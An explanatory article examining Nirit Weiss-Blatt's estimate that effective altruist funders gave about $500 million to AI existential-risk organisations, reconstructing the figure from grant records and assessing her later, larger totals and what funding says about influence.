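# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's tally of effective altruist funding for AI existential risk work

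## What the post says and where it appeared

Nirit Weiss-Blatt estimated that, by late 2023, funders in the effective altruism movement had given about $500 million to organisations concerned with human extinction from artificial intelligence. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Weiss-Blatt calls the funders, research groups, think tanks and campaigns that worry about such a risk from advanced AI the "AI existential risk ecosystem". She published the estimate on 5 December 2023 in her newsletter, AI Panic, under the title *Effective Altruism Funded the "AI Existential Risk" Ecosystem with Half a Billion Dollars*, and has since raised it. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's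 adviser on AI, was citing her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who began her career in technology public relations and then moved to journalism. According to her CV, she wrote her doctoral dissertation on tech bloggers and agenda-setting (how media coverage determines which issues the public thinks about), held a research fellowship at the University of Southern California and launched AI Panic in September 2023. In *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021), she studied the "techlash", the press's shift from celebrating big technology companies' product launches to focusing on their misdeeds. She has also written for the technology news site Techdirt since 2021, and her theme there has changed little. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary film, she wrote of a "well-oiled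 machine" behind AI panic.

Weiss-Blatt was looking into who funded claims about AI existential risk well before she compiled the tally. In April 2023, she criticized on Techdirt a much-quoted survey in which half of AI researchers supposedly put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more. She found that only 149 of the 738 respondents had answered the extinction question. She also examined the backers of AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey. They included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, and the FTX Future Fund had pledged up to $250,000 before FTX went bankrupt. She concluded that the group had an inherent bias, and compared it to an anti-vaccine activist researching vaccine safety. The December post applies the same reasoning to the whole field of AI existential risk and lists largely the same funders.

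### Effective altruism and the four funders

Effective altruists look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. The introductory essay on the movement's website, *Effective altruism in depth*, gives five examples: preventing pandemics, providing basic medical supplies for poor countries, AI alignment, ending factory farming and improving decision-making. AI alignment is the problem of making sure that AI systems keep furthering human values even when their abilities equal or exceed those of people. A movement that looks for neglected problems will often end up paying to create a field where hardly one exists, and it will regard that as success.

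In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, published in Techdirt in April 2024, Weiss-Blatt singled out 2016 as the year when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area and 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers-advice organisation, declared existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem.

Weiss-Blatt's tally of half a billion dollars counts money from four funders. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away most of their fortune. Open Philanthropy also funds a lot of work outside AI, including pandemic research at Johns Hopkins University. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

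The FTX Future Fund was the shortest-lived, running from February 2022 until Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which backed it, collapsed that November. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, often to individuals, and gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka, whom Weiss-Blatt described in 2024 as a fund manager for the LTFF, was also a grantmaker for SFF. Because of these overlaps in money and staff, "four funders" somewhat overstates how many separate sources of money and judgement there were.

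### The occasion

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the board's members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Altman returned within days, and the movement, whose reputation was already badly damaged, took much of the blame. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud earlier that month, and Politico had accused effective altruists of taking over Washington's AI policy.

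Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the movement's best-known defenders, answered the critics in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. He joked that people who disagreed about everything else agreed that effective altruists had only ever done two things: endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the OpenAI coup. A footnote to the essay bears on Weiss-Blatt's subject more than the joke does. Open Philanthropy had obtained a seat on OpenAI's board by supporting the company when it was still a non-profit, Alexander wrote, and that seat later passed to Toner. (He did not know how McCauley had got hers.)

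The psychologist Steven Pinker criticised effective altruism in a comment of 24 November, which Weiss-Blatt quoted in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. He said that he had been a fan of the movement until it "became cultish". He still approved of donations that kept people in Africa alive, but objected to funding "techies to fret about AI turning us into paperclips", a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal until it has consumed everything else. Eleven days later, Weiss-Blatt's post added up the funding for AI existential risk work, and Pinker then compared this with what the same sum could have done about malaria.

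### The argument

Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruists make preventing an AI apocalypse their top priority, and that billionaires who shared this view paid for institutes, research grants and scholarships. She also cited effective altruists' own claim to have founded the field of AI existential risk. She concluded that the field "did not arise organically" and that its size reflects its funding.

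Weiss-Blatt's claim about priorities fits the movement's core better than the movement as a whole. When Alexander's essay reached the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of November 2023, a commenter, elifland, objected that surveys suggested most of the movement's leaders and highly engaged members ranked global catastrophic risks and the long-term future above other causes. That supports her claim, but giving by ordinary donors is evidence against it. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, more than 150,000 people have used the research of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to give over $2 billion to the charities it recommends, which work mostly on health in poor countries.

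By April 2024 Weiss-Blatt had replied that global poverty was the movement's public face, meant to draw in recruits whom its leaders would then steer towards AI. As evidence, Weiss-Blatt cited old forum posts in which prominent members advised one another to keep quiet about AI in public. Some of those posts are quite damaging. Alexander wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". His defence in 2023 was that movements are coalitions, and that people who care about neglected tropical diseases tend to be the same people who care about the next pandemic or about superintelligence. The December argument requires only that the people who controlled the large grants took AI risk seriously, which Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision establishes, so it doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute.

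Weiss-Blatt's evidence from the movement's own statements is harder to interpret. She quoted Alexander's claim, from a list of the movement's achievements on Astral Codex Ten, that effective altruism "founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing". But Alexander warned at the top of the list that he would credit the movement with anything it had either funded or done, and that he was "slightly conflating EA, rationalism, and AI doomerism". (Rationalism here means the neighbouring online community, centred on the forum LessWrong, where much of the early worry about AI took shape.) The first achievement he listed under AI was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He credited the movement with it because at least two of the original paper's six authors were effective altruists, and they wrote it as part of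 OpenAI's safety team. His claim is therefore good evidence that effective altruists built much of the field, but weaker evidence that grants did, since he counted people and money together. The claim on the movement's website is narrower, crediting it only with "helping to create the field of AI alignment research".

How much Weiss-Blatt is claiming in her conclusion depends on what she means by "organically". People were arguing for the importance of existential risk before the first grant in her count. The Techdirt version of the tally starts in 2014, but she herself quotes William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, writing in November 2012 that for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, relieving global poverty "is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". If she meant instead that there would be far fewer institutes, fellowships and salaried researchers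 without a handful of rich donors, it is hard to find anyone who disagrees. The movement's introductory essay presents building a research field as one of the ways to tackle the problem, so on this reading she presented as an exposure something effective altruists had already been publicizing.

The post is still useful. A newspaper reader in 2023 who saw an institute, a think tank and a campaign group all warning about extinction could easily have assumed they were independent, when one grantmaker may have funded all three. A year later, Weiss-Blatt went further and wrote that following the money had revealed a top-down movement, not a grassroots one. She has allowed at least one exception. In December 2025, she described Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, as a loose band of volunteers without the billionaire backing that much of the ecosystem has.

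### Facts and framing

The post is "follow the money" journalism, in which the reporter explains a body of opinion by who funds it. Readers can check much of the post against the grant records, including whether the four funders made the grants, whether the grants come to roughly the stated sum, and whether the recipients work on extinction risk.

Other phrases in the post are judgements that grant records can't confirm. Weiss-Blatt wrote of an "inflated ecosystem", which assumes that the field has grown beyond its proper size. Effective altruists think it is too small. *Effective altruism in depth* counts a few thousand researchers working on alignment, and hundreds of thousands or even millions working on making AI more powerful. Her other label, "extinction alarmism", assumes that the danger is small, which the people she was writing about dispute. A warning can be well funded and still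 be right. A reader could accept every number in the post and reject both labels, and someone who thinks the fear of extinction is absurd would still think so if the total were half as large.

Weiss-Blatt also published a companion piece, the *Ultimate Guide to "AI Existential Risk" Ecosystem*, which catalogues the organisations involved. The post gives a total, which the reader is meant to imagine spread among the organisations in the guide. She has since used the guide as her standing reference for the wider ecosystem. By the end of 2024 she was writing of hundreds of organisations, and Fortune repeated that description a year later.

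### The Techdirt version

Many readers met the claim on Techdirt in Weiss-Blatt's article *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, a review of the year published on 22 December 2023. It restates the tally in one short section near the end. Techdirt did not republish the original post of 5 December, which her CV lists under her newsletter. Her Techdirt author page shows nothing between 26 April and 22 December. The section's heading dates the funding "since 2014". In the section, Weiss-Blatt named the four funders, pointed to public grant data and noted that the sum leaves out nearer-term concerns about AI, such as its effects on jobs, privacy and fairness.

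Readers reach the half-billion figure after going through a year of alarming headlines, two open letters and a string of quotations about the end of humanity, so it seems to explain all of it. But it doesn't explain the earlier letter well. That letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, came from the Future of Life Institute, and Weiss-Blatt reported that nearly 90 per cent of the institute's funds came from Elon Musk, who is not one of her four funders. The explanation fits the later statement better, which ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It came from the Center for AI Safety, which, by her account, drew over 90 per cent of its funds from Open Philanthropy.

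The Techdirt article is also harsher in tone. Techdirt heads its articles with the name of a joke department, and this one came "from the ai-doomerism-was-funded-by-a-cult dept", which went further than Pinker's word, "cultish". In the article itself, Weiss-Blatt wrote of an "influence operation" and of a campaign backed by tech billionaires. She also attributed more to the grants than she had before. Her newsletter post of 5 December used them to explain the field's size. In Techdirt she used them to explain how it "became such an influential subculture", and a few lines later she wrote that it had taken over the AI industry, press coverage of AI and AI regulation, all within 2023.

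## How the total was counted and how it grew

Weiss-Blatt said she found the data on the websites of effective altruist organisations, a portal called OpenBook, and Vipul Naik's list of donations. OpenBook and Naik's list mostly gather grants that funders have already published elsewhere, so they make the records easier to search but don't independently check them. The version of the tally on Techdirt lists the four funders but not how much each gave, so anyone who wants to check the half-billion total has to rebuild it.

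### Rebuilding the half billion

Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that the sum left out nearer-term concerns about AI. She put this definition in quotation marks but did not name its source. It matches, almost word for word, a guide to AI safety funding published earlier in 2023 to help people find grants. The guide added up grants from the main funders' public databases and described the same four funders in the same order as Weiss-Blatt. She almost certainly used it for the definition, and probably for the choice of funders too.

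It is harder to tell whether she also took the total from the guide, because its author later revised it and the two versions give different amounts for each funder's cumulative giving to AI safety.

| Funder | 2023 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $307 million | $336 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | $53 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | $32 million |
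| Long-Term Future Fund | $7.7 million | $10 million |
| Sum | about $377 million | about $431 million |

Neither column reaches $500 million. In December 2023 the guide had only the lower figures, which fall more than $120 million short. But the revised figures appear to run only to the end of 2023, so most of the extra grants were already public when Weiss-Blatt wrote, and she could have come close to $431 million by using the databases herself.

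Large gifts from outside the four funders close more of the gap. The revised guide's "other" category includes cryptocurrency donations of about $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). These donations bring the sum to about $471 million. Adding Elon Musk's $10 million gift to FLI in 2015 and a $4 million gift to MIRI from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would bring it to $485 million.

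Weiss-Blatt may have calculated her figure differently from this reconstruction. The reconstruction suggests that "half a billion" is roughly right if it means between $400 million and $500 million, and somewhat high if it covers only the four named funders.

Most of the half billion dollars arrived in the last four or five years of the period, so the Techdirt heading, "Since 2014", may be misleading. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours put effective altruist spending on AI safety at about $40 million in 2019, and by 2022 Open Philanthropy alone was giving about $73 million a year.

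### Choices that move the total

Funders often promise money for several years at once. In 2021 Open Philanthropy made a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and recorded the whole sum in its database under that year. This makes no difference over a long enough period, but a tally with a cut-off date will include money that recipients haven't yet received. If Open Philanthropy paid the Berkeley grant in equal annual parts, about $4.4 million was still unpaid at the end of 2023. Recording grants this way also makes annual totals fluctuate. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants fell from $73 million in 2022 to $46 million in 2023, which doesn't necessarily mean that it was losing interest.

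Open Philanthropy also funds the LTFF, so adding up both funders' grants counts some money twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022 and $3.1 million in 2023. The guide's author subtracted these transfers from the total. Weiss-Blatt didn't say whether she did the same, but it hardly matters for the 2023 figure. The LTFF's grants for AI safety came to about $10 million in all, so the error can't be more than about 2 per cent of the total.

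A similar problem arises with advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which moves most of its money by recommending grants for rich donors to make. A careless tally could count the same grant twice, once under the adviser and once under the donor.

The FTX money is more doubtful. The Future Fund had promised to give away up to $1 billion a year, but when its advisers resigned in November 2022, they said they believed it would be unable to honour most of its current grants (Fortune, 2022). The guide's $32 million excludes grants made after 1 August 2022, because many later recipients had to return their money in the bankruptcy. Even some of the earlier grants may never have been paid. For example, the guide lists $250,000 for AI Impacts that Weiss-Blatt had described only as a pledge. Excluding all the FTX money would reduce the half billion by about 6 per cent.

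All of these choices could make the total too high, but leaving out companies, universities and governments makes it too low as a measure of the whole field. The guide's author estimated that four companies (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture) were together spending about $32 million a year on their safety teams in 2023. This was a crude estimate, made by multiplying a guess at the number of safety staff by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover overheads. The plausible range was $19 million to $54 million.

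The estimate for academic work not funded by effective altruists ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, so the central guess of $1 million means little. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over two years, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, so public and effective altruist funding are not fully separate.

Government money could be larger than any of this. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. That was more than the total of about $80 million that Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF gave to AI safety that year.

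Weiss-Blatt was right to leave such spending out of a count of effective altruist money. But this means her total isn't the cost of the whole field, and it can't be used alone to work out the share that effective altruists paid.

### Whether all of it was about extinction

The definition that Weiss-Blatt borrowed covers work on reducing risks from advanced AI "such as existential risks". The words "such as" make the definition broad, and the funders' own labels broaden the count further. In Open Philanthropy's grants list, the category "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" includes $461,069 for Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in European technology policy. The FTX Future Fund's AI safety grants included $5 million for the non-profit Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference for work on making models harder to fool. Fortune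 described other FTX-backed prizes for finding ways malicious people could trick neural networks into causing harm, and a bank worried about fraud might fund much the same research.

The tally is a better measure of how much people worried about extinction have given to AI work than of how much work on extinction they have funded. These funders would answer that a system that is easy to trick becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. That may well be true, but it only explains why they gave the money.

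Some grants that arguably belong in the count are not filed under AI. For example, Open Philanthropy filed $602,000 for the running costs of EA Funds, which houses the LTFF, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Counting only grants with an AI label misses payments like this one, but adding the whole heading would also include work on other dangers, such as pandemics.

A critic could strike out dozens of small oddities of this kind, such as fellowships and prizes, without changing the total much. According to the revised guide, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average grant was $1.67 million. At that average, its $336 million implies about 200 grants. The smaller half can't have come to more than about $26 million, which is under 8 per cent of the $336 million. To change the total substantially, a critic would have to show that several of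 the very large grants didn't belong in it.

### Adding the Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency

Weiss-Blatt's next total was $883 million. In an X post saved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of links, she compared it with the original $500 million and said both were too low because neither included a $665 million gift to FLI. She wrote that the totals were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion with the gift included. The exact sums are $1.165 billion and $1.548 billion, so she rounded both down. She did not explain in the post how the original total had grown by $383 million.

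Buterin made the gift in cryptocurrency in 2021. It was larger than the entire original tally, so including it affects the total more than all the choices about double counting and FTX combined. There is a good case for including it, since a map of the money behind campaigns on extinction risk would seem incomplete without the largest single donation any of them had received.

But the original tally counted grants that funders had paid or promised to the people who would do the work, whereas Buterin's gift went to an organisation that could spend it, pass it on or keep it. If FLI used a tenth of the gift each year, that would add about $66 million to annual spending, which is close to what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2022 but far less than $665 million. A later tally that included both the gift and the grants FLI makes from it would count the same money twice. The dollar value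 is also less certain than it looks, because a gift of cryptocurrency is worth only what the recipient can sell it for.

The addition is hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's earlier claim that Musk had supplied nearly 90 per cent of FLI's funds. That may have been true of one year, but it can't be true of the institute's total funding if Buterin gave it $665 million.

The broader total also stretches the term "effective altruist". The original count covered four funders with clear ties to the movement. Buterin's gift went straight to FLI, so it counts as effective altruist money only if he or the institute is considered part of the movement. Weiss-Blatt's X post includes the gift without arguing for either. By November 2025, Fortune was crediting her with a figure of more than $1 billion and naming Buterin among the donors, so it appears to have used the broader total.

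### The $2.879 billion map

Weiss-Blatt's largest total is $2.879 billion, in a map of the ecosystem's funding dated 17 October 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $2.034 billion, or about 71 per cent. FLI and its network account for $486.2 million, SFF for $216 million and the grantmaker Macroscopic for $112.4 million. The remaining $30 million is from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

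Those five amounts make up the whole total, so the FTX Future Fund and the LTFF no longer appear as separate items. Schmidt is not usually considered an effective altruist, and including his money makes the map closer to a count of large AI safety donors than to her 2023 count of effective altruist giving.

The Coefficient Giving figure matters most, and the grantmaker's own numbers allow a rough test of it. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (spending meant to create a research field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. With the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given by the end of 2023, the total at the end of 2025 is $855 million, well under half of Weiss-Blatt's figure.

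The rest must come mainly from 2026, when Coefficient Giving said it was "on track to commit over $1 billion". Including that brings the sum to about $1.86 billion, reasonably close to $2.034 billion. When it wrote this in September, Coefficient Giving had already committed some of the money, including $352 million in August, and the remainder was a forecast.

A difference in definitions could easily explain the remaining $180 million or so. Longterm Wiki's online directory, *Longtermist Funders*, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2024 at about $50 million, less than a third of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving itself reports. The directory may be out of date, but the higher figure also includes security and field-building, which a narrow count of research grants would leave out. If the $336 million for earlier years leaves out similar spending, the true total under the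 wider definition is higher.

Even a firm commitment may be paid out over several years. Coefficient Giving announced a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI. Epoch AI's *Funders*, its list of larger donations, shows $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving for October 2026, one third of the renewal. Counting commitments instead of money received would therefore raise Epoch's figure for that autumn from $22.7 million to $68 million.

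The gap grows as grants get bigger and longer. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. If a map made in October 2026 counts such promises in full, its total includes money for salaries and computing time in 2028.

Transfers within a network of related organisations can also inflate a total. If FLI moved $50 million to an affiliate, which then gave it to university researchers, the two sets of accounts would show $100 million going out, although only $50 million had left the network. A total for the "FLI network" is sound only if it excludes these internal transfers, which, unlike the overlap between Open Philanthropy and the LTFF in 2023, could be large enough to matter. The map's figure for the network, $486.2 million, is also smaller than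 the full 2021 value of Buterin's gift, which Weiss-Blatt used in her X post, so the map can't be counting the gift at that value.

Weiss-Blatt left $868.4 million out of the map's total. Including it would have brought the total to about $3.75 billion.

The tally's rise from $500 million to $2.879 billion is a poor measure of how fast giving grew, because it also reflects a longer list of funders and money promised for later years. Coefficient Giving's annual figures are a better guide because they come from one organisation and cover one portfolio. By those figures, its commitments to AI work roughly doubled in 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026.

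## What the grant totals show about influence and value

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt cited the half billion dollars in funding to explain how a small subculture became influential. More precisely, the claim is that without this money, far fewer people would work on AI extinction risk, and the public and politicians would worry about it much less. The two parts of this claim need different evidence, because a donor can pay for an institute without persuading anyone outside it.

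A grant total can't establish the influence or the value of the funding. It records what donors gave, but their influence also depends on what would have happened if they hadn't given it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the field's donors and culture, explain the difficulty with an imaginary researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same idea as Alice, her grant may achieve little, since one of them would probably have found her results anyway. They also give a real case, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some people worried about AI risk say the grant helped to speed up AI, while others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and we can't tell who is right from the size of the grant.

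The grant totals are less useful than knowing whether organisations shrink when grants stop, whether public concern rose when the funding did, whether people whose income doesn't come from the grants share that concern, and whether officials acted differently because of someone whose salary a grant paid. There is some evidence on each question.

### How far the field depends on its donors

The claim about the field's size is well supported. Alexander's boast that effective altruists founded the field is partly about people, but Campos and Schiff write specifically about money. In their account, the field began on modest private donations, and Musk and other technology donors gave far more in 2015. Open Philanthropy started its AI programme the following year and soon became the field's main grantmaker. Its grants paid for training young researchers, supporting academics and creating new organisations.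 Campos and Schiff call the importance of this money "difficult to overstate".

According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, Redwood Research reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, and survived on its reserves. The drop doesn't prove that a donor withdrew, since a lab that books a multi-year grant all at once will show almost no revenue the year after. Either way, Redwood depended on a few very large gifts. Some groups have diversified their funding. METR, which tests powerful models before their release, grew out of an organisation that received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and now has donors outside effective altruism, including the Pew Charitable Trusts.

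Weiss-Blatt's own evidence of dependence was that Open Philanthropy provided over 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's money and Elon Musk nearly 90 per cent of FLI's, but both figures are less reliable than they appear.

The FLI figure probably comes from an April 2023 article in which Weiss-Blatt reported that the Musk Foundation had supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million budget for 2021. That is 87.5 per cent of only one year's budget, and Buterin made a far larger gift in the same year. Weiss-Blatt's omission of that gift in 2023 is understandable, because the Politico report that InfluenceWatch cites for it did not appear until March 2024.

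Musk's money isn't clearly effective altruist money. Campos and Schiff treat his 2015 gift to FLI as marking the arrival of a new kind of donor, less tied to the old community around MIRI, and they discuss the rise of the effective altruists separately.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Open Philanthropy's share of the Center for AI Safety's operating revenue at nearly half between 2022 and 2023, much lower than Weiss-Blatt's figure. The article's figure is not necessarily more reliable than hers, because the article makes at least one obvious error. It presents the $336 million Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety as the funder's giving to all causes since 2011. The two figures may also cover different periods. Open Philanthropy gave the center $5.2 million in late 2022, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and one grant of that size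 could have made up most of a small organisation's income for a year. On either figure, the center would have been much smaller without Open Philanthropy.

Without this funding, the movement might still have produced the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Campos and Schiff credit the news coverage of it largely to the signatories, who included the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies and did not need grants. But they also think the movement's long-standing ties with those companies made this alliance with their leaders possible, so money may have helped indirectly.

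### The fellows in Washington

Politico's October 2023 report came closest to linking a grant to a law. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists to work in government. By the time of the report, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license advanced AI.

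Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that advise Congress. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and he later testified to a Senate panel. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is good evidence that the testimony influenced Romney, but weaker evidence that the grant caused that influence. Alstott was circulating his proposal the same month RAND received its AI grant, so he had presumably formed his views earlier.

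Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy said in a document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity". Most of the senators' offices said their fellows worked under supervision or had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

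Effective altruists who discussed the report online disagreed about it. Some complained that Politico had let critics dismiss the danger as science fiction without examining the arguments for it. Others thought it was fair to raise the funder's links with AI companies. One guessed that Horizon would look ordinary compared with what other industries and foundations do in Washington. That may be right about lobbying in general, and Zwetsloot pointed out that other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. But there was less competition within AI policy. A source in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described the money for AI fellows and staff as "overwhelmingly lopsided".

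The first group of fellows cost about 0.6 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's half-billion-dollar total. Supporters and critics both told Politico that the network had grown because Congress had so few technical staff of its own, and in those conditions a small grant can have a large effect. If the fellows mattered as much as the critics feared, influence depends much more on where the money goes than on how much is spent, and the grand total is a poor guide to it. Stronger evidence of influence would be a bill or an amendment that changed because a fellow was involved.

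### Concern that came before the grants

Campos and Schiff date the field to the early 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called MIRI in 2000, at first to hasten the arrival of AI that could outdo people at any mental task. It turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy's AI programme. Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew on years of online discussion with MIRI's members for his book *Superintelligence*. They also had early connections with the industry. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

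Effective altruist grants did not create the worry about AI existential risk. But the field had rich patrons, including Thiel, almost from the start, and it stayed tiny until the larger sums arrived. The grants could still be the reason so many people now work on it.

Weiss-Blatt has herself argued that the conviction came before the money. In "Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch", published in Techdirt on 29 April 2024, she rejected the common view that the movement drifted from poverty to AI around 2016. She relied on the forum posts about keeping quiet in public and on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who argued that from the beginning the movement had talked about global poverty to newcomers and existential risk among insiders. She also quoted a 2011 exchange in which an influential member, writing as "utilitymonster", advised the movement's careers organisation to talk about "lives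 saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk".

The quotations show that AI was an early aim for several leading figures, but they are not enough to establish Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors. When Yudkowsky called existential risk "the actual plot", he was speaking for his own cause. Weiss-Blatt also cited a 2017 survey in which new members typically started with poverty and branched out later, but the same pattern would appear if they had heard an argument and found it convincing. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay just as hostile to the movement, describes longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future should take priority, as the position of "a conspicuous subset" of effective altruists. It says the founders adopted a name for this view only as the movement grew. The two accounts are partly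 compatible, since people can hold a view for years before naming it.

If Weiss-Blatt is right about the early aim, the movement's leaders already feared AI before they found the money to spread that fear, so being paid wasn't what made them afraid.

It is harder to say whether the idea spread to the public because of the money. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for about six years when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but until then AI had remained mostly a specialist subject. Campos and Schiff attribute the change to the new chatbots and their well-publicised failures. They add that three events in 2023 amplified it: the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the resignation from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field. In Weiss-Blatt's similar chronology in Techdirt, the turning point is a New York Times columnist's unsettling conversation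 with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, after which newspapers competed to print the most outlandish claims. These events could explain the change almost entirely without the grants, but the grants probably made it easy for journalists to find an expert on extinction in 2023.

Effective altruists have claimed more influence than the grant totals show. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander listed "Won the PR war" among the movement's achievements, citing a poll in which 70 per cent of US voters said that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a "global priority". The same phrase appears in the Center for AI Safety's statement. Voters can easily agree with a sentence that a pollster reads out, so the poll doesn't show that they had ever worried about the risk before.

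In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) quoted Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a prominent newsletter on effective altruism, as saying that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If so, the movement has had less effect on the public than either Alexander or Weiss-Blatt supposes. Adelstein also called the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt makes it look. Her map does contain hundreds of separate organisations, but so many of them apply to the same funder that their number is weak evidence of independence.

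Some people who worry about extinction don't need the grants. Hundreds of professors signed the 2023 statement. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the White House to slow their companies down, shortly before planned stock market listings that would make many of them rich. Both companies have old ties to effective altruism, so these employees are not a random sample of engineers. In April 2023 Weiss-Blatt offered another explanation for alarm inside the industry, arguing that Sam Altman's warnings were marketing because a product that might end the world sounds worth buying. That could explain a chief executive's warnings, but not why staff would ask the government to hold back their own employer.

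### When a funder's motives matter

Adelstein also replied that some wealthy people agreeing that AI is dangerous "isn't an argument against it". The economist John Quiggin had made a similar point during the Bankman-Fried scandal. He wrote in *In defence of effective altruism* (John Q, 2023) that inferring an idea is bad because a bad person asserts it is the worst kind of personal argument.

That is logically correct, but readers can't check everything for themselves, and they are right to ask who is paying when they have to take someone's word. For example, Weiss-Blatt criticised the AI Impacts survey by pointing out that only 81 people had put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Anyone can verify this from the data, and it would be true whoever had funded the survey. But no experiment can test the probabilities those people gave. Readers have to trust the respondents' judgement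 and the way the survey team chose and questioned them, and the funders' views are a reason to be careful about doing so.

A funder can also make a view look more widely held than it is without corrupting anyone. If it supports only people who already think the danger is serious, they may all be sincere, but agreement among ten of its institutes is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent opinions.

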